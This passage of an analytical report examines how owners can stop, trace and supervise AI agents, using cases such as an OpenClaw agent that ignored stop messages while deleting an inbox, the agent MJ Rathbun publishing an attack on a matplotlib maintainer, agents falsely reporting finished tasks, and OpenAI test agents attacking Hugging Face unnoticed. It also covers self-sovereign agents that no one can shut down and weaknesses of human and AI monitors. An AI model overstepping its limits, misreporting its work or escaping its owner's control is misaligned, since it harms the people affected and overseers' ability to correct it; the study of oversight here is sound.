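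The stop messages probably failed because of their wording. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a published change to the code, shows that until then the software recognized only the words "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt" and the command "/stop" as orders to stop. The word had to be the whole message, and none of Yue's three messages qualified. This explanation is not certain, because the sources do not give the version she was running.

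Anything else the user types during a run goes to the model as part of the conversation. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* describes the current default, in which the software adds the message to the task in progress the next time it calls the model. The model may or may not then change what it is doing. Within days of Yue's post, OpenClaw (2026) released a version with a longer list of stop phrases. The release notes do not name her, but the documentation now lists all three messages she typed.

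Many readers blamed Yue. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, they pointed out that she had given her instruction in the ordinary chat instead of OpenClaw's memory file, which survives compaction, and that a plain "stop" would have worked. Yue herself called it a rookie mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot has a duty to check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency, and that the designers have a duty not to make that check unduly difficult. By that standard, Yue should have found out how to stop the agent before she gave it her real inbox. But few people would think to check whether the message "STOP OPENCLAW" would work, and her earlier trial could not have warned her about compaction, because the test inbox was too small to trigger it.

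This is a single case, known mostly from her own account, and it involved emails instead of money. Still, the conditions were better than most owners will have. She is an expert, she was watching the screen as it happened, the computer was close enough to run to, and there was never any doubt that the agent was hers.

### Three ways to stop an agent

Yue tried one way of stopping an agent and succeeded with another. A third way, for agents that can spend money, is to take away their means of payment.

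| Method | What it does | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Message the agent | Ends the run if the software recognizes the command; otherwise the model reads the text and may or may not act on it | Wrong wording, or a model that carries on |
| Kill the process | Ends the program on the computer where it runs | The owner cannot reach the computer, or other programs that the agent started keep running |
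| Revoke the credentials | Leaves the agent running but unable to pay with that card, key or login | The agent has another means of payment, or the company receiving the payment doesn't check for revocation |

Sending a message is the most convenient way to stop an agent, but it is dependable only when ordinary code handles the message. Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* describes an assistant that people address in group chats. The software compares each message with a few exact words and, if one matches, runs a fixed action without calling the model. GoClaw's *Panic Stop* describes another agent tool, which lets users choose their own emergency phrases. With exact matching, a frightened user has to remember the exact words.

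Commands that sound alike can also do different things. According to All Things How, typing "/stop" in a chat ends OpenClaw's current session, while a separate command on the computer shuts down the program behind it. Neither is certain to stop background processes that the agent has started. OpenClaw's documentation has a separate procedure for those, which is to ask the agent to kill them.

Killing the process worked for Yue because it doesn't depend on the model. But it leaves the agent's permissions in place, so a restarted agent or a second copy can keep spending. It also doesn't affect payments already sent. GoClaw's documentation lists network requests already sent among the limits of its emergency stop.

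A user can cut off an agent's access to her money by revoking its credentials. She can cancel the virtual card, disconnect the agent from her wallet or change the password, possibly from her phone while the agent runs on a computer far away. Yue might have avoided the run by withdrawing the agent's access to her email account, if it had a login that she could cancel remotely. A digital-currency wallet may have no such login. If the agent has the key, the owner's best option is to use her own copy to transfer the remaining money elsewhere before the agent spends it. Banks and wallet providers can also cap or freeze spending without waiting for the owner.

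### How much an agent can spend before it stops

The cost of a slow stop is easy to estimate:

**Loss before a stop = spending rate × (time to notice + time to react + time for the stop to work)**

Suppose a faulty agent makes 40 payments of $5 each minute, spending $200 a minute. If the owner notices after six hours, the agent has spent $72,000. If she then needs ten minutes to find the right page and the card company takes another five to block the card, the loss rises to $75,000. Almost all of that loss comes from the six hours before she noticed. An alert that reached her within five minutes would cut the total time to 20 minutes and the loss to $4,000.

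Once the owner is watching, the other two terms matter more. Yue questioned the agent at 6:00 and was still typing stop messages at 6:03. At $200 a minute, those three minutes would have cost $600 before she started to run.

The same formula shows how quickly an owner has to act. An owner who can afford to lose $1,000 at that rate has five minutes in total to notice the problem, react and stop the agent. If she runs ten such agents and they all fail in the same way, she has 30 seconds. She has far longer if the agent spends slowly. At a tenth of a cent each, the 250,000 daily payments from the wallet that Bitquery found would cost $250, so a daily check might be enough.

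The calculation assumes a steady rate and counts every payment as unwanted. Refunds reduce the loss, and the loss cannot exceed the agent's balance or spending limit. The calculation doesn't help with a single purchase such as the running shoes, because the agent spends the full $112 at once. The user can prevent that loss only by catching the mistake before the agent pays.

### Traceable, controlled, both or neither

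An agent can be traceable without being under anyone's control, and the reverse is also possible.

| | Someone controls the agent | Nobody controls the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Traceable to a person** | A shopper's agent fills a basket, but cannot pay with her card until she has read the order and approved it. | Yue's agent, from the first deletion until she reached the Mac mini. |
| **Not traceable to a person** | A man holds the keys to a digital-currency wallet and signs each payment his agent proposes. No bank or exchange has checked who he is. | The agent MJ Rathbun, which published an attack on a volunteer programmer while its operator was anonymous and, it seemed, not paying attention. |

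The placement of the last example is uncertain. In February 2026, MJ Rathbun, another OpenClaw agent, offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, turned it down, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Willison wrote at the time that it was unclear whether the agent's operator was paying attention. The operator later contacted Shambaugh but remained anonymous. Some readers doubted that the agent had acted by itself, since anyone can tell an agent to write such a post. If the operator did so, the example belongs in the cell to the left, but outsiders had no way to check.

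## People named as owners who do not direct the agent

MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous, but tracing an agent's payments usually produces a name. That name may belong to a nominal principal, someone who is recorded as the person behind the agent but does not direct it.

Leaving an agent alone does not make someone a nominal principal. A user who tells an agent to reorder printer paper when stocks run low may not think about it for months, but she still directs it as long as it keeps to her purpose and would change course if she told it to. A nominal principal's wishes make no practical difference to the agent, because it follows someone else or nobody.

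A person can be named as an agent's owner without directing it in several ways. A front person lends their identity to someone else's agent, for money or because they were deceived. A student might take $100 to pass a wallet's identity check and never learn what the wallet is for. Someone may lend an account, like the man in the earlier example who let his brother run an agent on his. He knows who has the account and can take it back. A hands-off operator starts an agent and then gives it little attention. A company may have owners and officers on file while software makes every decision. An agent may also hold its own keys so that no human, including the person who launched it, can reach them.

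If the named owner is a front person or has lent out their account, someone else directs the agent, and questioning the owner may lead to that person. If the operator is inattentive, the company runs itself, or the keys are inaccessible, there may be nobody else to find.

### The operator of MJ Rathbun

The best-documented hands-off operator is the person behind MJ Rathbun, an agent that wrote an attack of about 1,100 words on Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code for matplotlib. Willison records that the agent wrote the code in response to a GitHub request labelled as a good first task.

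Shambaugh then reconstructed the agent's activity from GitHub's public data and reported his findings in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software did the work, but much weaker evidence about who decided on the attack, since a person needs only a minute to send an instruction.

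Shambaugh asked people running OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs. Anyone who claimed the agent had to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's post about an anonymous statement from the agent's operator. The operator had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. They had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about the work, and schedule all of this itself. After that, they said, they sent replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading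 it before it was published. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to act more professionally.

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, a file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality and that the agent reads at the start of each session. The file calls the agent a "scientific programming God", tells it to have strong opinions and not to stand down, and invites it to edit the file. The operator could not say when the lines about standing firm and free speech first appeared or changed, so the agent may have written or changed them itself.

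Much of this account depends on the operator's word. GitHub's records confirm when the agent offered its code, attacked Shambaugh and later apologized. But only the operator has described how short their messages to the agent were and what they left out, and no outsider has a copy of the conversation. The text of SOUL.md appears in the operator's statement and, without its last lines, on the agent's blog. The operator could post to that blog, so the second copy is not independent confirmation. An operator facing public anger also has reason to play down their own part.

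Shambaugh, the target of the attack, estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it with no agent involved. For the first explanation, he cites the speed of the writing, its factual errors and style, and the fact that the agent attacked nobody else. Against it, he notes that the operator could not be verified, waited six days to come forward and gave only a half-hearted apology.

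On either of the likelier accounts, the operator could have stopped the agent. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* points out that nobody knows why they left it running for six days after the attack. The account went quiet after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. An operator can switch off an autonomous agent, although the agent had argued in a GitHub comment that an operator can do little beyond adding a note to its instructions. Shambaugh advised against putting much weight on the comment, in which the agent also claimed to have deployed itself.

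He wants rules that trace agents to their owners and make operators liable. A verified name on the account would have let him write to the operator on the first day, but he would have needed the messages to learn whether the operator had ordered the attack.

### How company law looks for the person behind a company

Company law has dealt with owners in name only for much longer. A person who wants to hide can register a company in a cousin's name or pay a stranger to be its director. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, therefore tells banks to look for the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the customer. Its *FATF Recommendations* give banks a sequence to follow when the customer is a company:

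1. Identify the people who have a controlling share of the ownership. Countries may set a threshold, such as 25%.
2. If there is doubt that these people are the real owners, or if nobody controls the company through ownership, look for anyone who controls it by other means.
3. If neither step finds anyone, identify the person who holds the position of senior managing official.

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network issued the American version, the customer due diligence rule, in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. The bank must identify every individual who owns 25% or more of the company, and one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct it, such as the chief executive. If no individual owns 25%, the bank must still name someone who has that responsibility.

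Suppose five siblings each own 20% of a haulage company run by a hired manager, and a family agreement lets the eldest decide how all of them vote. None of the siblings reaches 25%, so the American form can be complete with only the manager's name on it. A bank that follows FATF's sequence should get to the eldest sibling at the second step, provided somebody tells it about the agreement. Without the agreement, the bank would record the manager at the third step.

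FATF also has rules for nominees, people who act as a company's director or shareholder on the instructions of someone else, called the nominator. FATF never counts a nominee director as the beneficial owner. Since it revised its standard in 2022, countries have had to apply at least one of three measures: make nominees disclose their status and their nominator, license them, or ban them.

Disclosure works for honest nominees, such as a law firm that provides a local director for a foreign client, but someone paid to hide the real owner will not disclose the arrangement. Banks also depend on what customers tell them. Under the American rule, a bank may generally rely on the names it receives unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on them, such as that the sole owner of a company moving millions is a 19-year-old student.

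The last step of FATF's sequence identifies a senior manager to contact. It does not show that this person controls the company, because the bank reaches this step only after failing to find a controller. The step is still useful because even a senior manager who has ignored the company for a year has the authority to open the accounts, give orders to staff and tell the bank to stop a payment.

### A control test for agents

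The same tests can be adapted to agents. The ownership test would be who put money into the wallet and who receives what the agent earns. The control test would be who can change the agent's goal, revoke its credentials and shut it down.

| Situation | Name on record | Who passes a control test |
|---|---|---|
| Front person | Whoever passed the identity check | Someone else, who is not on record |
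| Lent account | The account holder | The borrower, and partly the holder, who can close the account |
| Hands-off operator | The operator | The operator, who has the power and seldom uses it |
| Company run by software | An officer or shareholder | That person, if they can still change or stop the software |
| Agent with unreachable keys | Whoever launched it, if anyone knows | Nobody |

A control test of this kind shows whether a person can control the agent. MJ Rathbun's operator would have passed, because they could log in, send orders and shut the agent down. To learn whether an operator uses these powers, a bank or platform would have to ask how often the operator checks the agent and what alerts they receive, and then verify the answers.

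A front person could fill in a questionnaire about control as easily as an identity form, so a demonstration of control would be better evidence. A wallet provider could ask the named owner, without warning, to pause the agent within ten minutes. Shambaugh similarly asked for a key that only someone with access to the agent's accounts could have posted. The student who took $100 could pass only by reaching the real controller in time, and would need that help again at every later check. Passing would still show only that someone could stop the agent that day.

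If nobody passes the control check, a provider could copy the last step of FATF's sequence and record the most senior person available, perhaps the agent's developer. That step works poorly for agents because a company's manager has powers that come with the job, while the developer of an agent whose keys nobody can access may have none. Recording a name would give an injured party someone to sue, but it would also make the record look complete even though the check found nobody in control.

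The alternative is to record that the agent has no controller and refuse it an account. FATF already takes a similar position on bank customers, saying that a bank should not open an account if it cannot complete its checks on the customer. Refusal works only where the agent needs a company's permission to spend, so it would keep an agent off the card networks but would not stop it from using digital currency.

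*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) is speculative fiction about what might happen if a blockchain made human ownership of agents compulsory. It centres on an invented technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on the Ethereum blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. Hu and Fangting developed it as a game in which one side writes rules and the other attacks them, with language models helping to play both sides.

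The game starts from a plausible problem in which a man dies while his agent is trading and the blockchain has no record of his death. His family has the death certificate and a court order but nobody to serve them on. The designers add a registry of deaths to the imagined standard, along with a period in which the heir can claim the agent and a vote among verified humans to choose a new owner if no heir appears. The attackers then forge death certificates to steal agents from living owners, and the designers add more checks. In the last round, an agent buys identity credentials, hires people to pass biometric checks on its behalf, and registers an owner who does not exist, with all the paperwork in order.

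The story shows a weakness in the rule, but it isn't evidence that an agent has done such a thing or could. Hu and Fangting conclude that the game "does not converge", because every defence is a stricter check that the owner is human, which makes a fake human worth more. Those checks establish that a person exists, but not that the person can do anything to the agent. Asking the person without warning to pause the agent would at least test that.

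### A company with no members

Bayern, an American law professor, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that existing law already lets software run a company with no people in it. His argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form of company whose owners, called members, can arrange its affairs almost as they like in a contract called the operating agreement. It takes four steps:

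1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She transfers the software and some money to the company.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company without members.

The software has no rights of its own. The company is the legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and sue. But the software makes all of the company's decisions, and no human has the authority to overrule them.

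The fourth step is the contested one. Under a model statute adopted by several American states, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change, because the statute does not list it among the rules an agreement may not alter. For places that require a member, he later proposed having two LLCs own each other, with the same software running both.

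LoPucki, another American law professor, took the argument further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He argued that software can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and that a company can quickly move to another jurisdiction if its own forbids this. Governments would struggle to enforce a ban because they often do not know who controls the companies they register, and because they compete for registrations. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime, where having no human to punish is an advantage. He also pointed out that a company gives software an identity, so it can do business without revealing that it is software.

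Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), rejected the claim that existing LLC statutes let software act as a legal person in this way. Other critics expect judges to find some way to block the arrangement whatever the statutes say. Bayern answered such objections in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), arguing that modern statutes give the people who set up a company more freedom than the critics assume. He has a good case on the wording of the model statute, although a legislature could close the gap by making the 90-day rule mandatory. LoPucki would reply that some other state would then leave it open.

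A company with no members and no managers could not honestly meet the American due diligence rule for bank customers, which requires the name of one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the customer. It could stay out of the banking system and use digital currency, or it could hire someone to be its manager on paper. Hiring a manager would let it complete the bank's form, but that person would be a front for software.

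Companies with human owners but no human managers are a likelier development. Arbel and colleagues have proposed a legal form for them, the "Algorithmic Corporation", which AI systems would operate. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, accept that this form would give a court someone to address, but object that punishing the owners does not stop the agents. They compare the owners to what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the human nearest to an automated system who takes the blame for it despite having little control.

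The objection holds for agents that their owners cannot access. It is weaker for an ordinary business that rents servers in its own name, because the owners can shut the servers down. Those owners become principals in name only if they give that power away or if nobody at the company still knows how to use it.

### Agents that hold their own keys

A developer who wants to give that power away can use a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer chip that runs a program sealed off from the rest of the machine. The agent generates its wallet key inside the sealed area, where neither the developer nor the computer's administrator can read it. The chip can also issue a cryptographic proof that it is running a particular program, so outsiders can confirm that nobody has tampered with the program.

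People in the digital-currency business call such agents self-sovereign. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) uses the term for an agent that, once launched, holds its own keys and makes decisions without human intervention. In interviews for the paper, 13 people with experience of deploying agents on decentralized systems gave trust as the main reason for wanting one. An investor in an ordinary trading agent has to trust the developer not to steal the money, and sealed keys remove that worry.

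The interviews also show that "self-sovereign" agents can still have human controllers. One developer said he did not even have access to his agent's email or Twitter account. He also said that, under his company's system for managing keys, the holder of a single key, a group of signers or a vote can decide who may update the agent. With the single-key option, the key holder can rewrite the agent without touching its wallet. Another interviewee noted that the AI models behind these agents do not run on a blockchain and that the agents do much of their work on platforms that ordinary companies own.

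*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) distinguishes autonomy from sovereignty. An autonomous agent acts without continuous direction. It is sovereign to the extent that no single party can shut it down. Sovereignty depends on where the agent runs, not on how capable it is. The same agent is easy to stop on a company's cloud server but hard to stop in a sealed chip on a network of volunteers' computers.

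Hu and Rong compare three cases. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account, received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and its supporters launched a digital token whose market value peaked at $1 billion. But Twitter could have closed the chatbot's account at any time. Freysa was a game in which people tried to persuade an agent to hand over a prize fund. No human could overrule the agent's decisions about the money, though it decided nothing else. On Spore.fun, agents keep their keys in sealed chips, issue their own tokens to raise funds and can create new agents. Hu and Rong report that even the people who launched these agents cannot terminate them.

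That claim describes what the design prevents the launchers from doing, but other parties still have some power. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an agent pays for its own operation, can move between computers so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapts when conditions change. The paper acknowledges that no full example existed in April 2026, and it describes projects such as Spore.fun as fragile because most rely on a single source of income, usually issuing tokens. An agent with plenty of money can still depend on one host that can switch it off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise notes that a wallet does not free an agent from an operator who can shut down its model or servers.

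The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test at OpenAI in July 2026 were not sovereign either. The Hyperdimensional commentary *on the loose* notes that they did not copy themselves elsewhere or try to buy their own computing power. Its author expects that truly sovereign agents will come sooner or later and that they will have no human "owner".

For an agent with sealed keys, the word "owner" covers several roles that usually belong to one person. Someone launched the agent, someone may have the authority to update it, and investors in its token may profit from it. Software cannot own property under American law, and any human who claims the money in the agent's wallet cannot spend it. If a register has to name one owner, the best choice is whoever can update the agent. The person who launched it is easier to identify but may have no more power over it than a stranger.

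*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* calls this an "incapacitation gap", in which the authorities know who the person is but acting against that person doesn't stop the system. In an "accountability gap", by contrast, they cannot find anyone to act against. The example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, an Ethereum service that involves no AI and hides the source of digital currency by pooling many people's funds. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the software kept processing transactions. Sanctions did sharply reduce the money passing through it, because intermediaries complied with them.

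Some have suggested making the agent itself legally responsible. Qu and colleagues consider a limited legal personality, under which an injured party could sue an agent, a court could fine it, and the law could require it to carry insurance. They warn that people who profit from harm an agent causes could then let the agent take the blame. They would rather let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds while keeping its builders and beneficiaries liable. Seizing the funds would be difficult if only the agent could open its wallet.

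According to Hu and colleagues, Truth Terminal's creator, the artist Andy Ayrey, considered the more conventional solution of setting up a charitable trust to hold the AI's assets, with a board of trustees to guide its development. Trustees have legal duties, and a court can replace them if they neglect those duties. But the trustees could carry out their duties only if Ayrey also gave them the keys to the wallet and the authority to change the software.

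## Owners who cannot follow what their agents do

Trustees with the keys to an agent's wallet could stop its spending, but like ordinary owners, they would first have to notice that something was wrong. Suppose a landlord with 300 flats lets an agent arrange repairs. It reads tenants' messages, picks tradespeople, agrees prices and makes about 50 payments a day. She set the agent up, the money comes from her account, and she can switch it off from her phone, so she is not a nominal principal. But she knows little about boilers and has not read a tenant's message in months, so she may not notice if the agent pays for the wrong repairs.

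An argument in four steps concludes that she does not control the agent:

1. To control an activity, a person must be able to tell when it departs from what she wants.
2. When an agent acts very fast, or does work that takes expertise, its owner cannot tell this from the actions themselves.
3. She therefore relies on summaries, which come from the agent or from another AI system, and she cannot check those either.
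4. So she does not control the agent.

This argument is about the owner herself, whether or not some engineer meets the tracing condition. Its conclusion follows only if the agent's actions and the summaries are her only sources of information, but she usually has other sources.

### What a spending limit does without understanding

The landlord can cap the agent's spending at $10,000 a day. The cap works even if she knows nothing about boilers and doesn't notice a problem. To that extent she can control the agent without understanding what it does, so the first step of the argument is too strong.

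A spending cap limits the size of a mistake but does not control what the agent spends money on. Suppose one repair in ten is unnecessary, at an average of $150 each. The agent then wastes $750 a day, or $22,500 in a 30-day month, without coming near the cap. To stop the waste, someone has to recognize which repairs are unnecessary. The cap also does not prevent harm that involves no spending, such as giving a stranger the door code to a tenant's building.

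The landlord could not have judged a human property manager's decisions about boilers either, but delegating to a person comes with safeguards that an AI agent may lack. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and can correct him in conversation. His training and the customs of the workplace have already taught him much of what she expects. Owners cannot count on any of this with an AI agent, and talking to it may not change how it behaves afterwards. A property manager who takes kickbacks also risks losing his job and being prosecuted. Without these safeguards, an owner needs some other way to find out how the work is going.

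### Checking a sample

Nobody could read every payment made by the wallet that Bitquery found, since a single day's 250,000 payments would take about 69 hours at one second each. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind apply the management term "span of control" to this problem, meaning the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They argue that someone needs to establish how many agents a human expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error, and that this number will vary with the task.

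An owner doesn't have to read everything, though. If a share *f* of the payments is wrong and she checks *n* of them at random, then:

**Chance that the sample includes at least one wrong payment = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If 1% of payments are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one wrong payment, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The total number of payments hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so checking 300 works about as well for 250,000 payments as for 10,000.

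Sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters. If one payment in 250,000 empties the account, a sample of 300 has about a 0.1% chance of including it. The formula also assumes that the owner recognizes every wrong payment she checks. If she recognizes only 39% of them, which is how often programmers fixed hidden errors in a study described below, her chance of catching at least one in a sample of 300 falls from 95% to 69%. She would have to check about 770 payments to get back to 95%.

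Samples can reveal patterns that no single action shows. In Baum and colleagues' example, the research leader's agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, though, most of the people it turns away are students asking for supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The researcher would object to this pattern, and she could find it by sorting the week's refusals by who had asked, if she thought to sort them that way.

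An owner may have time to review an agent's actions but lack the expertise to judge them. The landlord could read 50 payments a day, but she still wouldn't know which boilers had needed repair. She could pay an independent plumber to inspect ten of them each month, which would put her in a position to judge. Tomašev and colleagues note that for tasks with serious consequences, the cost of such monitoring may make a human worker cheaper than an AI agent.

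### Evidence that the agent does not write

An agent's own account of its work can be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite a test of live agents by Shapira and colleagues, in which some agents reported that they had finished a task when the system they were working on showed otherwise. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller case from a study of a web-browsing agent. A participant ordering a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained two.

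The landlord has a better source for payments, because her bank keeps its ledger independently of the agent. If the agent reports a $480 boiler repair, she can check the ledger for a $480 payment to a plumbing firm, and for any payments the agent left out. But the ledger records amounts and recipients, not purposes, so a needed repair and a needless one look the same. The tenant can tell her whether the heating works now, and the plumber's invoice may list the work he did. But if the agent collects the invoices and reads the tenant's replies, this evidence reaches the landlord only through the agent unless she gets it herself.

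Tomašev and colleagues call the ease of checking a result its "verifiability", which varies widely between purchases. A traveller can check in a few seconds whether a plane ticket matches the dates she wanted, but it may take months to learn whether an agent has found a good lawyer. The argument that the owner cannot check the agent's summaries is therefore strong for advice, repairs and research, but weak for tickets and televisions.

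It also dismisses summaries and warnings from a second AI system too quickly. An owner who cannot follow that system's reasoning can still learn how often it is right by giving it cases whose answers she already knows, just as people test smoke alarms without understanding the sensor. The result depends on how well the cases are chosen, and two AI models may miss the same problems. Few owners will run such a test, so most will have to trust the provider's figures.

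### How carefully people approve an agent's actions

Owners can have better evidence than the argument assumes, but many do not use it. The largest body of data is on Claude Code, a software-writing agent from the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, it asked the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

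Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably for harmless commands, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point switched the requests off or told the software not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

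Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

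Anthropic's automatic checker, an AI classifier that reviews each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that humans had approved. The humans stopped only 6 that the checker had allowed. Adding a human reviewer would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, and 110 would have got past both.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the checker the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless, although they knew they were being evaluated. The article does not include the number of harmless commands the checker blocked, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, a sevenfold difference is too large for these problems alone to explain. Anthropic still recommends that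 people review changes to critical systems themselves.

Experienced users may supervise agents by watching for trouble instead of approving each step. Anthropic's usage figures from February 2026, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), show that users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. New users let the agent run a whole session without asking permission about 20% of the time, and that share grew with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The Decoder interprets the interruption figures as little change, although the rate nearly doubled. The figures do not show whether users interrupt at the right moments.

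### How well people find mistakes in finished work

A user who does not approve each step can still review the result. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers do this and also set limits beforehand, plan the work with the agent, and watch it in real time. Reviewing code an agent has written is difficult, and some developers treat passing the automated tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

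Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested what happens when that guarantee fails. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills six tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the automated checks fail in another two, and contained an error that the checks did not detect in the last two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

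Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). When they missed it, they were usually confident that the work was correct, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

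Seeing a mistake made participants more careful for a short time. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Halfway through the study, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, and their success with hidden errors rose from 28% to 51%. An owner who regularly learned which of her approvals were mistakes might improve in the same way, but most owners never find out.

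Purchases are easier to judge than code in some respects, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied tasks closer to everyday life. Their three studies each had 12 participants and used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool in which an agent browses the web while the user watches, corrects it or approves its steps. In one task the agent had to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent could not find the youth price and guessed it, and only three participants noticed.

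The second study compared ways of presenting the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the steps looked reasonable. The third study tested a new display built on the list. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The studies are small, and the participants in the first two worked for a large technology company, so the percentages are rough. But both research groups found that people were highly confident in work that contained a mistake.

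### Two cases in which the owner found out late

An owner with expert staff and monitoring software can still be slow to notice what its agents are doing, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's investigation.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
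| 8 | The main part of the attack began. |
| 11–13 | The attack reached its peak. |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed that it had come under attack. |
| 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. |
| 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert. |
| 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. |
| 21 | OpenAI said so publicly. |

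OpenAI identified its agents 12 days after the main attack began and a week after its peak. When it asked Hugging Face, the victim, to revoke the credentials involved, Hugging Face replied that it already had, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

The scale of the activity helps explain why nobody was reading the agents' messages as they were sent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined the events at OpenAI's request and identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. At ten seconds a message, one person would need about 194 hours to read all the messages. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and says it now monitors its agents' written reasoning and tool use more closely.

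This was an internal test with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would do such a thing. It is better evidence that owners can fail to notice what their agents do. Hugging Face knew about the attack but not whose agents were behind it, and OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. If Hugging Face had been able to trace the attack to OpenAI, it could have told the company on 16 July or earlier. Tracing can therefore give owners some control they would otherwise lack, because it lets other people warn them. But this works only when an agent's actions identify its owner, and an agent that breaks into a company's systems is unlikely to present a credential.

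The other case took longer to discover. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. The company learned of it in August, one to three months later, which was too late to stop it.

Chris Painter, METR's president, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that agents do so much so quickly that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) summarizes this testimony. Painter asked for more public information about how well safeguards work. Without it, an owner who depends on an AI monitor has to trust the provider's claims about how well the monitor works.

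### Setting rules before the agent starts

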